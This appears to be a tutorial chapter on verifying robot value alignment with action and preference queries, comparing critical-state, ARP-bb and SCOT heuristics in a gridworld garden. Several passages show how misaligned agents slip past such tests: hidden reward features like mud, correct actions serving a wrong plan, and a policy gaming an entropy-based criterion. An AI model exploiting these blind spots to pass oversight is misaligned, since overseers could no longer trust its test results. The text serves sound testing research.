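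If the robot does not choose in the assumed way, the calculation still produces a reward function, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that this need not be the robot's own. A sensible-looking result is therefore not reliable evidence that the tester's model of the robot was right. The tester can check the model by also querying a few states that Lemma 1 makes unnecessary. A robot that goes round at J2, left at J3 and through the bed at J1 is misaligned, and it is also not maximising any non-zero combination of path cells and bed cells. Right answers in such states do not prove rationality, but they would be surprising from a robot with an arbitrary table.

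### Features the tester has left out

A perfectly rational robot can still give that pattern of answers if it maximises a different reward. Suppose the three path cells round the bed at J1 are muddy and all the other path cells are dry. The human does not mind mud. The robot has the human's weights for path and bed cells, but it also subtracts 5 for each muddy cell. At J1, going round gives it a reward of −3 − 15 = −18, so it takes the route through the bed for −10. At J2 and J3 it does what the human wants. It therefore passes the two-query test, but its route from J1 scores 7 less than the best route under the human's reward.

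Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the reward function is linear over shared features, and they offer three replies. The first is that a linear reward can still be complicated, because a neural network can compute the features and use only its last layer to form the weighted sum. This addresses the objection that real preferences are not linear, but it doesn't help in the muddy path case, where the reward is linear but the tester's list is missing a feature.

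Their second reply is that robots can learn to share the human's features. Earlier work had produced robots that notice when their features cannot explain what a person does and ask for input about the missing one. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) develops a related idea. Its robot measures how much each feature varies across several demonstrations of a task. If people consistently keep a cup away from a laptop, the distance varies little, which suggests that it matters to them. A feature that varies widely may be one that the demonstrations failed to cover. The robot says in plain language which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations of those. In a simulated tabletop task and a study with a real robot arm, this recovered the reward function better than random requests did.

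The robot in that study looks for features that the demonstrations left unclear. Finding a feature that is missing from the list is harder. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also deals with unclear features, but it assumes a linear reward and a given list of candidates. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes the failure that follows when the list omits what the user cares about, and notes that earlier methods for correcting the list could each make only one type of change, such as adding or removing a feature.

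These methods are also for robots that are still learning and cooperate with their human teacher. A tester usually gets a finished robot and has to worry about features that affect the robot's reward but not the human's, like the mud. A robot that asks about gaps in its knowledge of the human may not mention those features.

The third reply is that a test can be useful even if the features match imperfectly. The tester needs only a linear approximation of the *human's* reward function to generate questions about actions or preferences, and he can put those questions to a robot that works from camera images. That approximation is enough to produce a test, but Lemma 1 also requires the *robot's* reward function to be linear in the same features. Without that, a wrong answer can still disprove exact alignment, but right answers no longer prove anything about other states. Brown and colleagues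 cite their pilot study with human preferences as a hint that such tests can work. The best test in that study classified 72 percent of the reward functions correctly, which is far from the certainty the lemma provides.

The tester could protect himself by listing more features, including some that the human does not care about. With a third feature for muddy cells, the rows become (3, −1, 3) for J1, (8, −1, 0) for J2 and (−2, 0, 0) for J3. The row for J1 is no longer a combination of the others, so he has to query J1 as well, and that query catches the robot that avoids mud. Each additional feature lets the test cover more kinds of robot but may add queries. If every cell had its own feature and no two routes shared a cell, each of the garden's 16 lookup tables would be the only optimal one under some reward function. Assuming that the robot is rational would then rule out none of the tables,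 and the tester would need all three queries, as he does when he assumes only that the robot follows a lookup table.

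## How the states to be queried are chosen

If a robot maximises some non-zero combination of path cells and bed cells, correct answers at J2 and J3 also determine its action at J1. In the garden, a tester can see this by comparing three inequalities, but in a larger environment he needs a procedure to choose the states. He can run it before seeing any robot, because it uses only the environment and the human's reward function.

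### Computing the smallest test directly

The most direct procedure is to search for the smallest reliable test. An appendix of *Value Alignment Verification* describes how this would work. The tester lists every policy the robot might have and picks out the misaligned ones. For each of these policies and each state, he estimates the probability d(π, s) that a query gets a wrong answer. If he queries every state in a set T once, and the robot makes a fresh choice each time, it passes with probability

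$$\Pr[\pi \text{ passes } T] = \prod_{s \in T}\big(1 - d(\pi, s)\big).$$

He then searches through all sets of states for the smallest one that keeps this probability below his limit for every misaligned policy.

The garden is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose the robot follows a lookup table that is optimal under some non-zero pair of weights. Leaving out J4, where every answer is right, there are six such tables. One is aligned, and the other five are:

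| Example of weights (path, bed) | Choices at J1, J2, J3 | Wrong at |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −5), robot A | round, through, left | J2 |
| (−1, −1) | through, through, left | J1, J2 |
| (1, −1) | round, round, right | J3 |
| (1, 5) | through, round, right | J1, J3 |
| (1, 10) | through, through, right | J1, J2, J3 |

The test must include J2, the only state where robot A makes a mistake, and J3, the only state where the robot with weights (1, −1) makes one. Every other misaligned table is wrong at J2 or J3, so these two queries are enough. J1 has the largest action gap in the garden, but querying it would not catch any more misaligned tables.

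This method quickly becomes impossible. A map of 10 by 10 cells with four possible moves in each cell has 4¹⁰⁰ lookup tables, a number with 61 digits, and 2¹⁰⁰ sets of states to search. Policies that choose at random can't be listed because there are infinitely many. Assuming the robot is rational shortens the list of policies, but the tester still has to find the remaining policies and then choose states so that each misaligned policy is wrong in at least one. Choosing these states is a *hitting set* problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case.

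Brown and Niekum (2018) faced the same difficulty in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they wanted to find the smallest set of demonstrations from which a learner could work out how to behave. A full search would have to simulate the learner on every possible set.

*Value Alignment Verification* offers three heuristics for choosing states when the robot can answer only action queries. Each uses a rule that the tester can compute in reasonable time, and the robot passes if it takes an optimal action in every chosen state. None guarantees that the test is as small as possible or that it will catch every misaligned robot.

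### Critical states

The simplest heuristic is to query the states where the choice of action matters most. It comes from *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* by Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), who call these states *critical*. They observed that in many tasks, most states are not critical. For example, a car on an empty motorway can speed up or slow down a little without much effect, but a car has to brake if the one in front brakes hard.

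To measure this, the tester compares the best action in a state with the average action there:

$$c(s) = V^{*}(s) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a} Q^{*}(s,a)$$

Here |A| is the number of available actions. The score c(s) is the average of the action gaps in s, counting zero for each optimal action. It equals the reward a robot would lose on average by choosing one action in s uniformly at random and acting optimally afterwards. The tester chooses a threshold t and queries every state with a score above t.

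In the garden, the scores are 3.5 at J1, 1 at J2, 1 at J3 and 0 at J4. With t = 2, the tester queries only J1. Robot A goes round the bed there and passes, although it would cut through the bed at J2. With t = 0.5, he queries J1, J2 and J3 and catches robot A, but he uses one more query than he needs for a rational robot that follows a lookup table. No threshold selects J2 and J3 without J1, because J1 has the highest score.

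Neither a high score nor a large action gap means that a robot is likely to make the mistake. Any robot that penalises path cells, and penalises bed cells more than three times as much, will go round at J1. At J2, it will go round only if the penalty for a bed cell is more than eight times as large. The right answer at J2 therefore excludes more of the robots that share the human's general preferences, even though J2 has the lower score.

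Averaging over actions can also hide a dangerous option. Suppose J1 had nine equally good ways round and one route through the bed. Cutting through would still lose 7, but the score would drop from 3.5 to 0.7, below the scores of J2 and J3. A tester worried about a single disastrous action could use the largest action gap in each state instead of the average.

The right threshold, like the right tolerance ε, depends on the scale of the rewards, so a value that works well in one environment may select every state or none in another.

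Huang and colleagues instead calculated the critical states from the robot's own action values and showed people what the robot did there, so that they could decide how far to trust it. Under robot A's own reward function, the scores are 1 at J1, 1.5 at J2 and 1 at J3. Robot A tramples the flowers at J2, the junction with the highest score, so a person who saw its choice there would notice the problem at once. But a tester with a black-box policy doesn't have access to the robot's action values, so he has to use the human's.

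Huang and colleagues also give a definition that needs only the policy. It treats a state as critical if the robot's policy has low *entropy* there, meaning that it puts nearly all its probability on a few actions. This works for robots trained to act as randomly as they can without losing much reward. It would not help to rank states by the human's optimal policy, which gives all its probability to one action at each of J1, J2 and J3 and so has the same entropy at all three. Even for their own robots, which were trained to act randomly, Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable, because a policy could learn to raise its entropy artificially. For example, it could vary a command among values that the environment cuts back to the same permitted maximum.

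Of the three heuristics, critical states require the least computation. The tester finds the optimal action values once, for example by value iteration, and then calculates one average per state. The number of queries is harder to control. If the garden had another thousand junctions exactly like J1, each would score 3.5, so with t = 2 the tester would query 1,001 junctions, and Robot A would give the right answer at every one.

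### Querying the edges of the polytope

The second heuristic avoids this repetition by using the inequalities that bound the aligned reward polytope. The tester keeps only those he needs and queries the states they came from. *Value Alignment Verification* calls this method ARP-bb, for "aligned reward polytope, black box". It has four steps:

1. Compute an optimal policy for the human's reward function and the feature totals that follow each action.
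2. In every state, subtract the totals for each suboptimal action from those for each optimal action. Each difference is a row of numbers, such as (8, −1) for J2, and stands for one inequality.
3. Remove rows that consist only of zeros, rows that point in almost the same direction as another row, and rows that follow from the others.
4. Query each state that produced one of the remaining rows, and fail the robot if any of its actions is suboptimal.

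The third step uses *linear programming*, a standard way to find the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear inequalities. To check a row, the tester sets it aside and looks for weights that satisfy all the other rows but violate this one. If there are none, the row is redundant and he deletes it. He also has to limit the weights, for example to between −1 and 1, because otherwise he could make any violation as large as he liked by scaling them up.

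For J1, the tester minimises 3w_p − w_b over all weights with 8w_p − w_b ≥ 0 and −2w_p ≥ 0. The minimum is zero, so any weights that satisfy the rows for J2 and J3 also satisfy the row for J1, and he deletes J1. For J2, he finds weights such as (−1, −5), which satisfy the rows for J1 and J3 but give 8 × (−1) + 5 = −3. These are robot A's weights, so he needs J2 to avoid missing robot A. For J3, he might find (1, −1), the weights of a robot that enjoys walking and dislikes trampling flowers.

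ARP-bb therefore selects J2 and J3, the same two junctions as the full search. It would still select only two junctions if the garden had a thousand copies of J1. The four robots do very differently on this test and on the two tests that use critical states:

| Robot | J1 only (critical states, t = 2) | J1, J2 and J3 (critical states, t = 0.5) | J2 and J3 (ARP-bb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | passes | fails | fails |
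| B | fails | fails | passes |
| C | passes 95% of the time | passes 95% of the time | passes |
| D | passes | passes if it goes round at J2 | passes if it goes round at J2 |

Robots B and C pass ARP-bb because they are wrong only at J1, the junction that the linear program removed. The tester loses his protection against robots without consistent preferences by skipping the query at J1. The single query at J1 catches robot B but misses robot A, which is perfectly rational.

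The computation takes more work than finding critical states. A map of 10 by 10 cells with four moves per cell can have up to 400 rows, and the tester runs a linear program for each row left after he removes duplicates. These programs are small because each has only as many unknowns as there are features. He still has to find an optimal policy only once, for the human's reward function.

The number of rows that remain depends largely on the number of features. With two features, the polytope is a wedge with at most two edges, so ARP-bb never needs more than two rows, however large the environment. With three features, the polytope is a cone that can have any number of flat sides. More features therefore allow longer tests, and a larger environment can also lengthen them. Tests that ask about rewards in single states need at most one question per feature, but that limit does not apply here.

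### How a rational robot can pass

ARP-bb can miss a misaligned robot, even one that is rational and never faces a tie, because the robot may choose the right action as part of a wrong plan.

Suppose the garden also contains the two junctions from the earlier example of such a plan, labelled K1 and K2. From K1, the robot can reach the gate by going right over six path cells, or by going left over one path cell to K2 and then over either three path cells or one bed cell. The human's best route goes left and crosses four path cells. The row for K1 is (4, 0) − (6, 0) = (−2, 0), the same as for J3. The row for K2 is (3, −1), which is redundant because it is the same as the row for J1.

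The tester now needs J2 and either J3 or K1. Brown and colleagues remove duplicate rows arbitrarily, so their program might keep either one. Suppose it keeps K1, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for each path cell and 6 for each bed cell:

| Junction | The robot's own totals | Choice | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J2 | round 8, through 6 | round | yes |
| K1 | left 7, right 6 | left | yes |
| K2 | path 3, bed 6 | bed | no |
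| J3 | left 2, right 4 | right | no |

The robot goes left at K1 only because it is heading for the flower bed behind K2. It passes the test by answering both questions correctly, but from K1 it earns −11 under the human's reward function instead of −4. The robot would have failed if the program had kept J3. Although the two rows are identical, J3 is the better query because a trip from J3 involves no later choice that the robot could be planning for.

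When several states produce the same row, a tester could choose one where the robot has few decisions left to make, which requires no extra queries. Such a state won't always exist, since in a gridworld the robot can usually turn in any direction at every step. The tester could also follow the optimal route from K1 and query the robot at each junction along it.

### Set cover optimal teaching

The third heuristic, *set cover optimal teaching* (SCOT), does follow whole routes. Brown and Niekum developed it for a teacher who demonstrates optimal behaviour to a learner that uses inverse reinforcement learning. The learner infers that each demonstrated action is at least as good as the alternatives, which gives it inequalities about the reward weights. The teacher wants to convey all the inequalities that matter with as few demonstrations as possible.

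SCOT starts much like ARP-bb. It computes an optimal policy and the inequalities that define the policy's consistent reward set, then removes the redundant inequalities. Next, it generates candidate demonstrations by following the optimal policy from each possible starting state for a fixed number of steps. Brown and Niekum consider one run per starting state sufficient if the policy is deterministic. For each candidate, SCOT lists the inequalities that a learner could derive from the demonstrated actions.

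Choosing the demonstrations is then a *set cover* problem, where the goal is to find the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. SCOT solves it greedily, repeatedly picking the demonstration that covers the most inequalities not yet covered, until all are covered.

Brown and Niekum prove an approximation guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. For greedy methods of this kind, the guarantee normally applies to how much a fixed number of picks can cover. For example, five greedy picks cover at least 63 percent as many inequalities as the best five demonstrations would. The finished set may not be close in size to the smallest one, because in a general set cover problem the greedy solution can be larger by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of items.

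Brown and colleagues turn the lesson, a set of chosen demonstrations, into a test by hiding the actions. At each state in the demonstrations, the tester asks the robot which action it would take and checks the answer against the human's reward function.

In the original garden, SCOT chooses the trips from J2 and J3 if demonstrations may start at any junction. The trip from J2 contains the junction and eight path cells, and the trip from J3 contains the junction and two path cells. A tester who queried every state on both trips would ask twelve questions, but he can skip the ten path cells because the robot has only one possible action in each. In most gridworlds, the robot can move in several directions from every cell, so the tester can't skip states this way without examining each one more closely.

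The extra questions are useful in the garden with K1 and K2. To cover the row (−2, 0), SCOT can choose the trip from J3 or the trip from K1. On the first trip, the robot that likes flower beds fails at J3. On the second, it answers correctly at K1 but fails at K2, where the tester asks only because the optimal route passes through it. Following a route can reveal why a robot made an earlier choice that looked correct.

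SCOT takes the most computation of the three heuristics because it adds the greedy search to nearly all the steps of ARP-bb, but it is still fast on small maps. Brown and Niekum tried it on 20 random maps of 9 by 9 cells with eight features. It took about one second per map and chose an average of 17 demonstrations, each a single action. A learner that received them chose the wrong action in 0.7 percent of states.

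They compared SCOT with an earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes, which chooses the demonstrations that most reduce the volume of reward weights still possible. The earlier method estimates that volume by drawing random points. With ten million points per estimate, it took nearly three hours per map and stopped after eight or nine demonstrations, and the learner then chose wrongly in 19 percent of states. One cause was that random points measure volume poorly when there are many features. Another was that the teacher sometimes demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state. The weights then have to satisfy an equation exactly, which leaves a flat region with no volume, so the method stops even if the region still contains many wrong reward functions.

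These results concern learners, which pick one reward function that fits the demonstrations. A robot under test may have any reward function that fits its answers. But the two problems are similar enough to suggest that a test for eight features may need more than eight action queries, even on a map with only 81 cells.

### Results in gridworlds

Brown and colleagues first tried their tests on two small maps, based on gridworlds that other researchers had designed for studying AI safety. On the lava map, the human's reward is 50 for the green goal cell, −1 for each white cell and −50 for each red lava cell. Two comparisons between trajectories define the aligned region. The robot must prefer reaching the goal to wandering across white cells, and a detour across white cells to a shorter path through lava. ARP-bb also needs only two states here. In each, one wrong move followed by optimal behaviour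 gives the feature totals for one of the two comparisons.

Two preferences were also enough on the other map, the island with water. Like the garden, both maps have a simple reward function that creates the same few trade-offs in many places. This favours ARP-bb, which treats all those places as equivalent.

A broader comparison used random maps with different numbers of cells and features. Each combination had 50 maps, with randomly placed features and a random reward function for the human. Each map also had 50 more sets of reward weights, and an optimal policy was computed for each set. With duplicates removed, these policies were the robots under test. Moves were deterministic, and a robot that tried to leave the map stayed where it was.

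Since the test subjects were misaligned robots, "accuracy" in this experiment is the share of them that failed the test. The heuristics compared as follows:

| Heuristic | Misaligned robots that passed | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Critical states | few with a low threshold, many more with a high one | highest; grows with the size of the map |
| SCOT | very few | lower than for critical states |
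| ARP-bb | some | low; grows with the number of features |

The main text of *Value Alignment Verification* is inconsistent about whether SCOT or ARP-bb was more accurate. The appendix with the detailed results calls SCOT's accuracy nearly perfect and ARP-bb's high, and reports occasional false positives for both. SCOT could plausibly be more accurate, because it uses more queries and checks the robot's later choices along each route.

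For critical states, Brown and colleagues used a threshold of 0.2, chosen to keep false positives low without making the test too long. They could use a single threshold because they had scaled all the reward weight vectors to the same length, which limits how large the action gaps can be. A tester in a new environment would have to find a suitable threshold and would need some misaligned robots to try it on.

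On larger maps with the same number of features, there were more critical states, although the reward function was no more complicated. The example of the thousand copies of J1 shows the same problem. The number of inequalities for ARP-bb rose with the number of features, as expected from the geometry of the polytope. The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on the environment. ARP-bb suits large maps with few features and saves fewer queries on small maps with many.

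*[Re] Value Alignment Verification* appeared in May 2022 in *ReScience C*, a journal for replications. Panigrahi and Patnaik rewrote the program from scratch, but consulted the original code and wrote to its authors with questions. Panigrahi and Patnaik report high accuracy and low rates of false positives and false negatives, and conclude that the methods work in all the settings they tried.

The replication makes it unlikely that a programming error caused the original results. It is weaker evidence about how well the tests would work on robots from other sources, because it follows the original design. We can learn little about the three heuristics from the low rate of false negatives, because they are designed never to reject an exactly aligned robot.

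### Random robots and near misses

An error rate from such an experiment depends on which misaligned robots are tested. Brown and colleagues drew the robots' weights at random from all directions, independently of the human's. Most of these robots are badly wrong. With two features, three in four have the wrong sign for at least one, so their weights reward something the human's penalize, or the reverse. With eight features, all but one in 256 have at least one wrong sign.

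Developers usually try to give a robot the right reward function, so their faulty robots are likely to be more like robot A than like random robots. Robot A's reward function penalizes both path cells and bed cells, but in the wrong proportion. A test that catches nearly all random robots may miss most robots like A.

The garden shows how large the difference can be. For a rational robot, only the ratio and the signs of the two weights matter, so one can represent each robot by a direction on a circle. The aligned directions cover about 7 of the 360 degrees. A test at J1 and J3 passes about 18 degrees, which means that it passes 11 of the 353 misaligned degrees, or 3 percent. The following table compares this with two other ways of choosing the robots. One counts each of the five misaligned policies once. The other uses near misses, with a penalty of 1 for each path cell and a penalty for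 bed cells drawn evenly from the range 1 to 20:

| States queried | Random directions | Each policy once | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 49% | 40% | 71% |
| J1 and J3 | 3% | 20% | 71% |
| J2 and J3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the shares of misaligned robots that pass. With random directions, the test at J1 and J3 looks almost as good as the one at J2 and J3. With near misses, the J1 and J3 test passes every misaligned robot whose penalty for a bed cell is between 3 and 8, which is 71 percent of them. Its queries at J3 catch none of these robots, because all of them prefer short trips and go left.

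Removing duplicate policies, as Brown and colleagues did, changes the mixture again. Robot A's policy covers only 11 degrees of the circle, but it then counts as much as a policy that covers 162. Rare policies get more weight this way if they appear among the 50 draws, but on a map with many features, some near misses probably won't appear.

In their driving experiments, where the tester has to learn the human's reward function from her preferences, Brown and colleagues drew the robots' weights from a distribution around the human's weights. They adjusted its spread until about half of the robots were aligned. Using the same procedure on the random maps would have made the test harder for all three heuristics and would probably have shown the differences between them more clearly.

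Every robot on the random maps also maximised a reward function over the same features as the human's. The maps included no robots like B and C, and none with a short planning horizon or a dislike of mud that those features don't capture. ARP-bb protects least against such robots, because it skips every state where a rational robot's action could be inferred from its other answers. The experiment measures how many queries the tester avoids by skipping those states, but not how many irrational robots he would miss as a result.

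A tester who isn't sure what kind of robot he has can combine the heuristics. He could start with the few states that ARP-bb selects, which catch near misses like robot A, and then query the states with the highest critical-state scores, where a mistake would lose the most reward. In the garden, this means querying J2, J3 and then J1, which saves him no queries. With a thousand copies of J1, he could query J2, J3 and a random sample of the copies. If he samples 59 copies and the robot answers correctly at all of them, he can be 95 percent confident that it errs at no more than about one in twenty of the copies.

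## When the human's reward function is not written down

All three heuristics for choosing states start from the human's reward weights, but the owner of the garden may not know hers. She can easily say that she would rather have the robot walk eight cells around the flower bed than step on it, though she has probably never thought of a bed cell as ten times as bad as a path cell. The tester still needs an answer key that lists the right actions for each state he queries. He can infer her reward function from simple questions and use it to compute the key, or he can let her judge the robot's actions.

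### What a wrong answer key does

Suppose the owner guesses that the penalty for a bed cell is 5, although her choices would show that it is 10. At J2, the tester then compares a penalty of 8 for going round with a penalty of 5 for going through the bed, so his key gives "through the bed" as the only right answer. Robot A passes every query because the tester made the key from the same reward function that the robot uses. A robot that always goes round at J2, as the owner wants, fails. More queries won't correct this, because the tester would grade them with the same wrong key.

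The error also changes which questions the tester asks. With a bed cost of 5, the row for J2 becomes (−8, 1). The row for J1 is still (3, −1), so the two rows add up to (−5, 0), which is 2.5 times the row for J3. ARP-bb therefore drops J3 and queries J1 and J2 instead of J2 and J3.

But the tester doesn't need the exact cost. Any bed cost above 8 gives the right key for the whole garden, and any cost above 3 gives the right key for J1. The key is most likely to be wrong at J2, where her choice is close, but the tester needs J2 to catch robot A. So the queries that best detect a slightly wrong robot are the ones where the tester most needs an accurate key.

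An owner who has written down a reward function can check it against her own preferences. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward function's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. In its user study, 73 percent of participants preferred having the score and a visualisation alongside the reward function. In the garden, a single comparison would reveal a mismatch, because the owner prefers eight path cells to one bed cell, but a bed penalty of 5 reverses that ranking.

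### Inferring the reward function from preferences

If she has written nothing down, the tester can build up an estimate from such comparisons. He has to allow for mistakes in her answers, and a common way to do so is the Bradley–Terry model. If two trips have total rewards R₁ and R₂, the model gives the probability that she prefers the first as

$$\Pr[\text{first trip preferred}] = \frac{e^{\beta R_1}}{e^{\beta R_1} + e^{\beta R_2}}$$

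β describes how reliable she is. With β = 0 she answers at random, and with a very large β she almost never picks the worse trip. After each answer, the tester multiplies each candidate reward function's probability by the probability of that answer under that function, then rescales the products to sum to 1. The result is a *posterior*, a probability distribution over reward functions given her answers so far.

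Suppose the tester knows that a path cell costs 1 and considers every whole number from 1 to 20 equally likely as the cost of a bed cell. The probability that a bed cell costs more than 8 is then 60 percent. If the human says she prefers eight path cells to one bed cell, this probability rises to 92 percent with β = 1, and it rises to 97 percent if she gives the same answer again. If she had instead said she prefers three path cells to one bed cell, it would have risen only to 69 percent, because she would probably give that answer with most of the candidate costs.

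*Active preference elicitation* is a way of choosing such questions automatically. After each answer, the algorithm looks for the pair of trajectories whose comparison should tell it most about the weights. *Value Alignment Verification* uses an existing algorithm of this kind as the first of four steps that turn a person's preferences into a test:

1. Ask the person to compare pairs of trajectories, and compute the posterior over reward weights.
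2. Remove duplicate questions. The algorithm may ask the same one several times because it expects some wrong answers.
3. Remove questions where the two trajectories differ too little in value.
4. Remove questions whose answers follow from the others, using linear programming as ARP-bb does.

The remaining questions form the test, and the person's answers are the key. The robot passes if it prefers the same option as the person in every pair. Each pair gives one inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy, and together these inequalities approximate the aligned reward polytope. The test also works when states and actions are continuous, as in driving, where a tester can't list them all to find the exact inequalities.

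The third step allows for the tolerance ε, so that a robot does not fail for disagreeing about two trips that are almost equally good. If Φ(ξ) stands for the discounted feature totals of a trajectory ξ, and the person prefers ξᵢ to ξⱼ, the tester keeps the question only if

$$\hat{w} \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi_i) - \Phi(\xi_j)\big) \ge \varepsilon$$

Here ŵ is the posterior mean of the weights. With the owner's true weights, comparing eight path cells with one bed cell gives a difference of 2. For ε = 3, the tester would drop this question, and robot A, which is aligned at that tolerance, could pass.

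The filter can go wrong when the estimate is poor. After the owner's first answer in the example above, the average penalty for a bed cell is about 14. The estimated difference is then 6 instead of 2, so the tester keeps the question for ε = 3 and wrongly fails robot A. Brown and colleagues also tried requiring a high posterior probability that the difference exceeds ε. The results were similar, so they used the simpler average.

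Questions that work well for learning what a person wants may be too strict for testing a robot. Suppose the algorithm asks the owner to compare twelve path cells with one bed cell. She prefers the bed cell, since her penalty for it is 10. A robot with a bed penalty of 15 prefers the twelve path cells, so it fails the test. But no junction in the garden has a detour longer than eight cells, so this robot always takes the owner's preferred route and is exactly aligned.

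Brown and colleagues acknowledge that alignment requires the robot to know which actions are best, while in these questions the robot must often rank two trajectories that are both worse than the best available one. When they added randomly generated questions and answered them with the estimated weights, the tests became so strict that almost no reward function passed. They suggest that future tests compare a trajectory that is optimal under the estimated weights with worse ones. These comparisons would be closer to the rows of the polytope.

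### The driving experiment

Brown and colleagues tried the four steps in a simulated driving task. In each question, the person chooses the better of two possible paths for a car in traffic. A program with a hidden, randomly drawn reward function took the person's place. They built tests from 10, 25, 50 or 100 of the program's preferences, with tolerances from 0 to 5, and repeated the experiment ten times with different hidden reward functions.

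The best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six of the original 100 questions. More preferences always improved accuracy, but the gains were small beyond 50 preferences. Since about half of the reward functions were aligned, guessing would usually have scored about 50 percent. When Brown and colleagues couldn't achieve this balance, they used the last reasonable set, and accuracy is harder to interpret in those cases. The perfect scores came from the best of about 2,000 tests (51 tolerances, four numbers of preferences and ten repetitions), so a tester who builds only one should expect lower accuracy.

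The test for which reward functions were really aligned matters even more. Each repetition included more than 1,000 questions from the algorithm, and a reward function counted as aligned if it agreed with the hidden one on every question compatible with the tolerance. Nobody calculated how much reward a car would lose from each state, which the definition of ε-alignment requires. The experiment therefore shows that a few questions can predict the result of a much longer questionnaire of the same kind. A robot like the one with a bed cost of 15 would have counted as misaligned on both the short and the long questionnaire.

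These tests also never query an action. The "robots" were lists of weights, and the program computed their preferences by adding up rewards. A tester could not use this test on a black-box policy that only steers a car. He could use the estimated weights to calculate optimal actions and then choose action queries with one of the heuristics, but the driving experiment did not try this. Any error in the weights would carry over into his answer key, as with the bed cost of 5.

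The pilot study with real human preferences used the authors' own preferences, and accuracy peaked at 72 percent. As the tolerance increased, the test dropped more of the questions they answered unreliably, and fewer aligned reward functions failed. At a tolerance of about 1, most aligned reward functions passed, and dropping more questions mainly allowed misaligned ones to pass.

It is unclear how much of the drop from 100 to 72 percent is due to human inconsistency. The features may not have captured everything the authors cared about when they compared trajectories. The labels, which depended on how a single trajectory looked, were also less reliable than in the simulation, so a correct rejection of a reward function could be counted as an error.

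### Letting the person judge the actions

The tester can avoid inferring a reward function by showing the owner what the robot does in selected states and asking whether she approves. This works with a black-box policy, but the owner has to do some planning in her head. To judge robot A at J2, she must know how long the route around the bed is. If she thinks it is fifteen cells, she will approve of the robot going through the bed.

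Huang and colleagues, whose critical states underlie one of the heuristics, tested how well people draw such conclusions. In their first study, 72 people recruited online judged robots playing the video game Pong. One group read only that the robot won 95 percent of its games. The other five groups each saw a different set of what were supposedly the robot's critical states, along with what it did in them. Huang and colleagues had made up these sets. One showed one wrong action, one left out one state that mattered, two each included one state that didn't matter much, and one was correct. All participants then said in which of six situations they would take control from the robot.

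The second study used two policies that had learned to drive on a simulated motorway. One trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed about once in 700 steps. The other trained for only 3,000 rounds and crashed about once in 640 steps, but it failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Sixty people saw both policies, either in ten critical states each, in random states, or in a one-minute drive. To avoid showing ten versions of the same situation, Huang and colleagues sorted the most critical states into ten groups of similar ones and picked one from each.

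| Study | Result | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Less trust after seeing a wrong action | yes (p < 0.0001) |
| Pong | Less trust when a state that matters was missing, or one that doesn't was included | no |
| Pong | Taking control more often after seeing a wrong action | in two of the six situations (p < 0.01 and p = 0.05) |
| Driving | Higher trust in the better policy after seeing critical states | no |
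| Driving | More agreement with the better policy about which states are critical | yes (p = 0.01) |
| Driving | Taking control more often from the worse policy after seeing critical states | yes (p = 0.001) |
| Driving | The same after seeing random states or a one-minute drive | no |

People notice a wrong action when they see one, but they are much worse at noticing that something is missing. This supports using action queries with a human judge, provided that the tester picks the states. If the states are chosen using the robot's own action values, as in the driving study, the test will leave out any important state that those values don't mark as important, and the person may not notice the omission.

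The driving study also tested an easier task than verification. Its participants had to tell a better policy from a worse one, while a tester has to decide whether a single policy is good enough. People who had seen critical states took control less often from both policies, which is an improvement only if the policy deserves the extra trust.

The two studies are also fairly small, with about 12 people per group in Pong and 20 in driving. The choice of states may also depend on the method. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts eight works that summarise a policy by its critical states and notes that they define critical states differently.

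Human judges also raise false alarms. In Pong, almost half of the participants who had seen the robot act correctly in its critical states still took control in similar ones. One wrong answer disproves exact alignment if the answer key is correct, but one disapproval from a fallible judge doesn't. Suppose the owner rejects one in twenty correct actions. An aligned robot then fails a test of ten states 40 percent of the time. If the tester shows her each rejected action again and counts only repeated rejections, this falls to 2.5 percent, provided her errors are independent. But if she is wrong about the length of the path at J2, she will give the same verdict each time she sees the action.

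### Recent studies with human judges

People may also overestimate a robot, especially after trying to improve it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked participants to correct an agent that collected coloured balls in a gridworld with lava. The system then switched to whichever of several pre-trained policies best matched the corrections, and most participants could accept or reject the change. The instructions said that an update could make the agent worse, but participants still tended to assume that their feedback had helped.

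Seeing the old and new policies side by side helped people recognise both good and bad updates, and it worked best on a map where the policies' scores differed most. People who saw that map did better than those who saw a random map or the one on which they had given feedback. However, Solomon and colleagues found the map with the largest difference by using a scoring rule that they had also explained to the participants. A tester without a reward function can find states where two policies act differently, but can't calculate which differences matter most. Solomon and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score over 18 maps, so the correct choice could still do something terrible on one of them.

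Researchers who compare robot arms often rely on the same kind of judgement. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators watch two policies attempt the same task on a real robot, estimate how far each got, and say which they prefer. Their preferences contain information that the success scores don't. For example, two policies may both finish a task, but one succeeds at the first attempt while the other drops the object too early.

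A tester can also test the judges. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) has people compare videos of simulated robots and requires them to describe what each robot did before they choose. The first ten pairs have known answers, and anyone who gets fewer than eight right can't continue. This quiz excludes most people who guess at random, since they would pass only about once in 18 attempts. But a judge who is right 80 percent of the time passes about two times in three and then gets about one in five comparisons wrong. The quiz also needs an answer key, which is easy to make for obvious cases and hard for close ones such as J2.

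### Approving explanations instead of actions

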